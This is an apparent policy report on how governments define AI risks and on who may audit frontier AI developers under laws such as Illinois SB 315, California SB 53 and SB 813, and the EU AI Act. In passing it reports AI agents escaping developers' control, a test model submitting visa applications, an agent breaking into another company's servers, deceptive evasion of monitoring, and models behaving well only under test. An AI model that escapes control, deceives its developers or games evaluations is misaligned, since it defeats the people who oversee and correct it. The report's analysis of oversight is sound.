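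The Trump administration's view of AI risks has changed more than the terms it uses for them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a June 2026 order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". After several AI agents escaped their developers' control that year, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, with a defence undersecretary as one of its vice-chairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Lutnick's 2025 list of examples did not include the third subject. By 2026, loss of control was a demonstrable risk, and the government gave the work of responding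 to it first to intelligence and defence officials.

### The European Union keeps both kinds of risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does so in two largely separate parts.

One part of the Act regulates uses of AI and lists some as high-risk, including choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must examine its training data for bias and design it so that a person can oversee it. National authorities enforce these duties, and Article 70 requires their staff to understand AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation. On paper, the Act therefore creates work for lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers.

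The other part of the Act regulates models. A general-purpose model falls under the rules on "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this work, with advice from a scientific panel whose members must have technical expertise in AI and be independent of the developers.

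Systemic risk could include discrimination, because the Act's definition mentions harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The accompanying code of practice, written by experts, narrowed it in practice. Its first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version of July 2025 requires developers who sign it to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must also consider whether there are other systemic risks, but they make the first judgment themselves.

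The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027. Model evaluators therefore gained jurisdiction in the EU more than a year before equality specialists.

China also addresses discrimination and state security in a single set of rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other characteristics. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Much of the resulting work goes to people who judge whether a text is politically acceptable, a skill that none of the Western definitions requires. The measures do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer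 to the public, so they would not cover an agent still being tested.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most exact of these definitions. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

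- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be one of a few listed crimes, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts alignment researchers' central worry, which goes back to Wiener, into a statute. The law doesn't require anyone to show that the model has aims of its own.

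The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, which differed from California's. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and it uses the same revenue figure. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

With thresholds like these, a company can't easily argue that the law doesn't apply to it, because it knows its revenue and can estimate its computing before it has tested anything. But the thresholds are crude measures of danger, since a small model designed for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

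SB 53's list of routes to harm excludes more than its thresholds do. If a hiring model built on a frontier system cost 200,000 women $10,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's threshold for property damage. The harm still would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because discrimination is not on the list.

| Boundary | What it covers | What it leaves out | Whose expertise it calls for |
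|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, risks from models themselves | Bias and freedom of speech | Weapons scientists, security specialists, crime researchers, alignment researchers |
| US federal centre, from June 2025 | "Demonstrable" threats to national security, and foreign models | Bias; loss of control was not named until 2026 | Security and weapons specialists, measurement scientists, intelligence analysts |
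| EU AI Act | Health, safety and rights in listed uses; systemic risk from the largest models | Military uses and most research before release | Equality and data protection lawyers for uses; model evaluators for systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Mass casualties or very large damage by listed routes | Discrimination, smaller harms and smaller models | Model evaluators, weapons and security specialists, compliance lawyers |

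### The escaped agent

An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers falls within the subject matter of all four boundaries, but the responses would vary considerably. Britain's institute would want to study the incident both as a cyberattack and as a case of risk from the model itself, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

The US task force's first case was a related incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, Stan reports. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", and the defence undersecretary is to build a system for developers to report breaches. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, so for now a company that reports late is more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

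In the EU, developers who follow the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. This rule is harder to apply to an unreleased model, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into someone else's servers is acting in the real world, but its developer can argue that it didn't intend to test the agent there.

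It is unclear whether California's law requires a developer to report an agent that got round its controls but hurt nobody. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and most of the incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. If nobody was hurt, the incident would count only if the agent used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that used access left unsecured, without deceiving its developer, might not qualify.

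Somebody therefore has to decide whether the agent deceived its developer or merely exploited a mistake. This is a diagnosis in Abbott's sense, and alignment researchers are best trained to make it. The researchers with access to the logs mostly work for the developer, so a legal duty to report may depend on the judgment of the developer's own staff.

### The hiring model

By contrast, the British and American institutes would not examine the hiring model at all, although the employer using it would be breaking the law in both countries. A woman who was turned down for a job could bring a claim under Britain's Equality Act or the US Civil Rights Act. But she would first have to suspect that software had ranked her lower, and neither institute's model evaluators would help her show it.

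The EU's high-risk rules suit the case best. The supplier would have to check for bias before selling the system, and an equality body could ask for the documents. These duties don't yet apply. The Act also requires some organizations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but this requirement falls mainly on public bodies and a few businesses such as lenders and insurers, so a private employer would usually be exempt.

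The American states have dealt with discrimination in laws separate from those on frontier AI. California has had rules on automated decisions in employment since October 2025, and Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring since January 2026. This division is sensible if each office can get the help it needs. In Illinois, a job applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the Department of Human Rights, whose investigators know employment law. The state's frontier law pays for experts in testing models but gives them no reason to examine the applicant's case.

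## Who is allowed to audit AI developers

When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the developer's staff usually investigate and decide whether the law requires a report. Several governments now want an outsider to check these judgments. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave, while an auditor compares a developer's conduct or claims with a standard and reports the result. A law that requires either one creates paid work, and its criteria for who qualifies determine who can bid for it.

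### Two professions in one Illinois sentence

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its bill, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it that July. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York, which rely mostly on developers' reports about themselves.

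The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". They must also show competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules accountants follow when they examine a company's financial statements, on matters such as independence, planning and evidence. The act does not define the phrase or require auditors to hold an accountant's licence. The strict accounting meaning is a poor match for audits of AI developers, because accountants use a different set of rules, called attestation standards, to report on subjects other than financial statements, such as a data centre's security. If the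 phrase is read more loosely to mean whatever careful auditors generally do, a research organisation could comply by planning its work, keeping its evidence and declaring its conflicts of interest.

The requirement for safety expertise recognises the alignment researchers' claim only indirectly, because an auditor can meet it by having experience of hiring experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore lead the audit and pay a few evaluators to do the technical part, which Abbott would call subordination. An evaluator could also lead the audit and hire accountants. The lead auditor has to sign the report, but the act doesn't specify which profession that person should come from.

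An earlier Illinois bill was much vaguer about who could be an auditor. In February 2025 Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the house, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) in the Illinois General Assembly. Its synopsis specified only "a reputable third-party auditor", a description that members of any profession could claim. The 2026 wording requires two kinds of knowledge, each held by a particular group, and probably few organisations have both.

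### What an Illinois auditor would check

The auditor mostly checks compliance. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

Suppose a developer commits, in a published framework, to stop testing whenever an agent escapes. An auditor could ask for the records of each escape, check whether testing stopped, and find out who could have overruled the order to stop. Accountants routinely do this kind of work, but they are less prepared to judge whether the test environment was adequate or whether the agent had escaped before and hidden it.

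The act leaves those technical questions mainly to evaluators. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act treats auditor and evaluator as separate roles and requires only the auditor, so a developer could apparently report that it had involved no evaluators.

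Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some incentive to be lenient.

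The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine for ignoring it would be less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. Developers probably have more to lose from customers and journalists reading a bad report than from the fine.

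### Private regulators for hire

California took a different route, based on an idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, who had compared AI rewards with incomplete contracts, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their plan, a government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them, and requires each AI company to hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete for customers, and the government revokes the licence of any that does a bad job.

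The plan is attractive because governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, while a private regulator can pay them well. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, so officials must be able to tell a lax regulator from an efficient one. They can do this for self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to compare rates. They can't do the same for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because lax and careful regulators would both have a record of zero.

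In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 turned the private regulators into independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. The first version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have made occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven, and had nothing to do with AI.

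The first AI version, in 2025, let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a defence against a lawsuit. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Either protection would have given companies a reason to buy voluntary certification. The next version dropped the protection and proposed a state commission to designate IVOs.

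### Accountants in the drafts of SB 813

The 2026 drafts are most interesting for what happened to accountants:

| Version | Who would set the criteria | Place for accountants | Place for AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | A commission of seven | A seat for the president of the state Board of Accountancy or a deputy | Seats for an AI safety academic and two AI businesses |
| 1 July | The same commission | A seat for a practising accountant who has worked on AI assurance | The same seats |
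| A later draft | The Government Operations Agency, with no commission | No seat, but still on the list of groups to consult | Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies |
| Law of 9 September | The same agency | Not named | The same working groups |

The July change benefited accountants. The president of the Board of Accountancy, which licenses and disciplines accountants for the state, would have sat on the commission as a public official. The replacement was to be somebody "who represents the accounting and auditing profession". The other amendments printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) also helped the profession. They added accountancy bodies to the sources of standards that the commission had to study, and redefined the minimum standard for an AI system around its "operational effectiveness"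 and its internal controls, terms accountants use in their own reports.

By September the seat was gone because the whole commission had been removed, and every mention of accountants was gone too. The drafts don't show who asked for which changes, so we can't tell from them whether AI companies or safety groups pushed the accountants out. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the commission on the grounds that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI.

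The deletion of accountants from the list of groups to consult looks more deliberate, because the other groups stayed, but it may not have been meant to exclude them. The list had named accountants first and then "AI auditors that are not certified public accountants". Someone may have shortened the two entries to "AI auditors", which still includes any accountant who audits AI.

It is also unclear who asked for the July changes that benefited accountants. The committee attributed them to feedback from interested parties, but no accountancy body is registered as a supporter or opponent of the bill.

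The revision removed accountants from the list, but it also brought the definition of an audit closer to the work they do. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The revised definition, which became law, covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also directs the agency to consider the standards of auditing and assurance organisations, to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept existing audit reports if they are good enough.

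Evaluators also gained, because an organisation that wants to become an IVO must show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the right measurements, which is roughly what evaluators do. It doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. So California, like Illinois, drew on both professions' claims, but it defined the two professions separately.

The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria. A companion bill, AB 1405, was to create a public registry of AI auditors. The July draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version has no such condition.

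The law expressly allows companies not to use IVOs. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under an accepted standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. California has therefore prepared to approve IVOs for a regulatory market without requiring companies to hire them, and it has removed most of the legal protection that might have persuaded companies to do so.

The California law covers more kinds of harm than the Illinois one. An Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risk, so it would not cover the hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men. In California, an auditor could check a company's controls against the state's rules on automated decisions in employment, but the audit is voluntary, and an employer who had ordered the discrimination would be unlikely to request one.

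### Washington's licence and its December deadline

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have the federal AI centre license IVOs and set their qualifications. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

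The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed the act. This is a broader job than the one in Illinois, where an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a weak framework. It also requires more of the evaluators' knowledge, because judging whether a framework for controlling AI agents is adequate depends on knowing how agents get out of control.

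The federal centre could also suspend or revoke an IVO's licence, so the auditors' independence would depend partly on the centre's. If the centre's staff kept reporting informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes, an auditor that displeased the president's officials might fear losing its licence.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

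1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This arrangement is very close to the way large companies handle their accounts, where managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside accounting firm examines the result, and the board's audit committee hears from all three. Accountants would find it familiar, but the accord does not name any profession, and it allows an evaluator to do the external check.

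Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the White House published dates for these promises. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any such standards to audit. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The published commitments name no audit firm. They also call only for an "auditor", while the accord also allows an evaluator, although "auditor"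 may just be shorthand.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched early but found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception covers a possible shortage of competent evaluators, but it could also give developers a reason not to look very hard.

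### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that satisfy the same law can differ greatly in how much they establish. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). At each higher level, the auditor has more access to the company and relies less on its unverified claims.

Suppose a developer claims that no agent escaped from its test environments last year. An audit of that claim might go like this:

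- Level 1: over a limited period, the auditor tests particular systems and reads the incident reports that the company supplies. The conclusion depends heavily on the company's honesty.
- Level 2: the auditor also interviews engineers and reads internal records from across the company, and can compare the reports with what staff wrote at the time.
- Level 3: the auditor has access over a much longer period, chooses which records to examine, and can be fairly confident that the company has left out nothing important.
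- Level 4: the auditor checks continuously, using methods that should still work if the company is trying to deceive it, for example by altering its logs.

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels require tools that researchers have not yet developed.

The Illinois act does not specify a level, and the accord is even vaguer. The act requires auditors to look at how the whole company manages risk, which suggests the second level, but a developer could keep the audit closer to the first by enforcing every permitted restriction on notes and copies.

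The scale mainly measures how well an audit protects against a dishonest company. A model that behaves well only during tests could mislead both an honest company and its auditor, even if the auditor had read all of the company's documents. To guard against that, auditors need better ways of testing and examining models as well as better access to the company. Evaluators base much of their claim to the auditing role on this problem.

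### Evaluators and accountants

The main candidates to audit AI developers have already begun to make their case. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported SB 315, says people broadly expect that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He thinks they could also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi.

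Evaluators have the technical knowledge to audit AI developers. METR, for example, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete by itself. An accounting firm could hire a few evaluators, but it might not know which of them to believe when they disagreed.

Anthropic supports a version of the evaluators' claim. In June 2026 it proposed that the law should require developers to engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were justified. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. He wanted the government to be able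 to block the release of models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aeroplanes.

Accountants might reasonably complain that this proposal comes from a company whose leaders trained in the same field as the evaluators. Many evaluators also share friends, funders and former employers with the people they would examine. A small non-profit that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to publish harsh findings. An evaluator that did shoddy work might lose a grant, but no professional body could stop it from working.

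Accountants do have such bodies. One of them called accountancy "a regulated profession grounded in trust" in a press release carried by National Law Review (*Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*). According to a joint report described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the profession is ideally placed to check AI systems, and many firms already sell such services. EY has its own framework for AI at the companies it audits, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators*.

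The main precedent for accountants auditing AI developers is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a company protects the data it handles for other businesses. A comment submitted to the California Privacy Protection Agency cites these reports as proof that accountants can assess cybersecurity, which once seemed as foreign to them as AI. The criteria for the reports are now being revised to cover AI, and KPMG runs training on the changes.

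In Abbott's terms, the accountants' abstraction is "assurance". Whenever one party relies on another's claim, an independent professional can test that claim against agreed criteria. The claim can be about a company's profits, a data centre's locks or an AI agent's behaviour, and some accountants would apply the idea more widely. According to Journal of Accountancy, one accountant used AI to solve a 40-year-old mathematical problem and now sees a "golden opportunity" for the profession in checking such work.

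The weakness of auditing against "agreed criteria" is that the criteria may be inadequate. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its deception test on every model, kept the results and had the right person sign them, and still give the company a clean report when the test can't detect deception. Abbott saw this weakness in very general abstractions, and accountants have done little work on frontier safety specifically.

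### Security assessors, insurers and bias auditors

Security assessors already test companies' defences and certify them against published standards. Avani Desai runs one such firm, Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the same firm to design and assess its controls, agree on a narrow scope that excludes the main risks, and present the result as independent oversight.

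Desai thinks the work needs both evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, because neither background is enough for all of it. This view benefits a firm that could employ both, but it is also roughly what the Illinois act requires. These occupations already overlap, since Schellman describes itself as both a top 50 accounting firm and a provider of security certificates.

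Insurers have a stake in auditing AI because they cover the cost of its failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, based on a standard called AIUC-1. AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, are piloting a service that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. They expect a full launch in early 2027.

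The argument for insurers is that they lose money if they are too lenient. An accounting firm collects its fee whether or not the AI agent later deletes a customer's database, but an insurer might have to pay for the loss. This incentive works best for frequent, moderate losses that insurers can price. It gives much less protection against a disaster that costs more than the policy covers, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody can make a claim. The Illinois ban on financial interests would probably also stop an insurer from auditing a developer it covers.

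Journalists and AI ethics researchers have a different tradition of auditing, usually starting without the company's permission. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether people will commit further crimes, and found that it rated Black defendants as riskier than white ones even after allowing for age, sex and criminal record. An earlier investigation found that a flight-booking system American Airlines shared with its competitors in the 1980s listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential listing was the competitive reason for creating the system.

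People in this tradition know how to find harms that a company would rather not discuss, and they don't depend on the company for their fees. But they can study only what an outsider can see. Auditors under the frontier laws get far more access, but those laws direct them towards catastrophic risks, so bias auditors have gained little from the laws so far.

### "Virtually non-existent"

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote to oppose AB 1405, the AI auditor registry bill. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said there were no standards for carrying out audits or rules for auditors' conduct. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who have a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct.

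The Assembly committee thought this might explain why audit requirements kept failing in California. By July 2026 legislators had put such requirements into seven AI bills, including an early version of SB 53, but none of the requirements had been enacted. The companies had an interest in avoiding audits, but their objection had merit, because an incompetent audit can be worse than none if customers and regulators relax, as they may.

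Supporters of audits can reply that the profession doesn't exist because nobody has had to pay for it. Few people will train for years to do work that companies can decline. Requiring companies to hire auditors gives people a reason to train, as American securities law did for accountants in the 1930s. Illinois allowed about eighteen months between signing its act and the first audits. A firm can recruit staff and write a manual in that time, but it will have little chance to learn whether its audits find anything.

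A short deadline also favours organisations with large staffs. The Big Four accounting firms could assign people to several developers at once, while a research non-profit might have to abandon other work to audit one. The obligation could therefore expand the accounting profession's business without creating a new profession.

The trade associations combined two complaints that need different solutions. Accountancy already has rules on independence, confidentiality and record-keeping, and evaluators could adopt most of them fairly quickly. But nobody has a settled standard for how much evidence is needed to show that a model will stay under control, and an accountant's certificate does not supply one. That standard has to come from research. Requiring audits may increase funding for the research but can't guarantee a result by January 2028.

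In California, working groups convened by the Government Operations Agency will help identify the standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, but they work for companies that the auditors may one day examine.

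## How earlier oversight work was divided between professions

Illinois has given auditors until January 2028 to start checking AI developers. Earlier professions took between a few months and a century to establish themselves in comparable work. Six cases are similar enough to be useful comparisons: auditing company accounts, auditing online platforms, auditing hiring software, protecting personal data, certifying aircraft, and overseeing the ethics of medical research.

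### Accountants and company accounts

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors, but the auditors didn't have to know any accounting. Shareholders usually elected one of themselves to look over the books. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it for all registered companies in 1900. In between, companies increasingly hired professional accountants, many of whom had made their living from bankruptcies. Accountants were therefore already doing the work in practice long before 1948, when Parliament largely reserved public company audits for members of recognised accountancy bodies.

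American accountants gained their oversight role in a few months. After the stock market crash of 1929, senators working on the Securities Act considered having government auditors check companies' accounts. Arthur Carter, president of New York's society of certified public accountants, told them in 1933 that private accountants should do it. When a senator asked who would audit the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress chose the accountants. States had been licensing them since 1896 and the large firms already had trained staff, whereas the government would have had to set up a new inspectorate.

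The auditing profession then largely regulated itself for almost seventy years. From the late 1970s the big firms reviewed one another's work. In January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed such a review by Deloitte. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so an auditor who upset the client stood to lose much more than the audit fee.

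The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 ended self-regulation for the auditors of listed companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish audit firms. Only two of the board's five members could be accountants. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But accountants kept the audits and gained work, because they now also had to report on companies' internal financial controls.

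Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they check its system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. The audit then reassures outsiders whether or not anybody controls the underlying work. When a scandal exposes a failure of control, governments tend to order more audits. Power's argument is hard to test on company accounts, because nobody can count the frauds that audits deter. The European Union's audits of online platforms are a better test, because several audit firms applied the same law and the platforms had to publish the results.

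### The same firms audit the platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers had long wanted such a check because they often doubted the data that platforms published about themselves, as Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The act requires auditors to have technical skills and to judge compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a phrase accountants use. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes these provisions as foundations for a new industry of algorithm auditing.

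Long-established accounting firms have so far done most of the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* For the other two, Wikipedia hired the AI specialist Holistic AI, and X (formerly Twitter) hired FTI Consulting. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* points out that many of the big firms already did business with the platforms.

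*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accountants who did the audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, interview managers and repeat procedures to see whether those procedures work as described. These methods suit a system for approving payments, because such a system will probably keep working the same way from one day to the next.

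A recommendation system changes with its users, and a company's description of it may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research using accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed them. An auditor could easily miss this error when reading TikTok's documents, but would have a good chance of finding it with test accounts. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them.

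Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the text of the law as its criteria for auditing Facebook and added the company's own definitions where it had them. Its contract with the company stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" about how the company designed, ran and monitored its algorithms, although these were one of the main reasons for the law.

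Auditors also declined to give opinions on several obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, because they argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. That is a reason for caution, but it means there is no second opinion where one would be most useful. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the act as listing only three possible opinions, "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

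FTI, by contrast, gave opinions on X's management of risks to society despite an open investigation, and some of them were negative. X refused to carry out the recommendations on those points, saying that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry's practice of withholding an opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert reports that of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

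The platform audits fit Power's account fairly well, but the comparison between FTI and the others is imperfect because X may have broken more rules than its competitors. The EU had also given auditors few benchmarks, and Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that the result of an audit therefore depended on which firm did it. The firms are now helping to supply those benchmarks. KPMG, one of the auditors, compared the second round of reports on 23 services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). If platforms and auditors start treating such comparisons as the standard, the accountants will have gained some of the abstract knowledge that Abbott thought a profession needs.

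### Hiring software in New York

Large accounting firms played little part in the first law to require audits of commercial algorithms, New York City's Local Law 144. Civil rights advocates had pressed the city for years to regulate algorithms, starting with the ones it used itself, and the council passed the law in late 2021. Under the law, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

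The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

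Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The employer who tells a hiring model to rank women below equally qualified men could avoid publishing anything by saying that a recruiter's judgment counts for more.

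*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this freedom. In late 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

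The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no report may have no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers may have withheld unfavourable results, since several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. Both findings can be true because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

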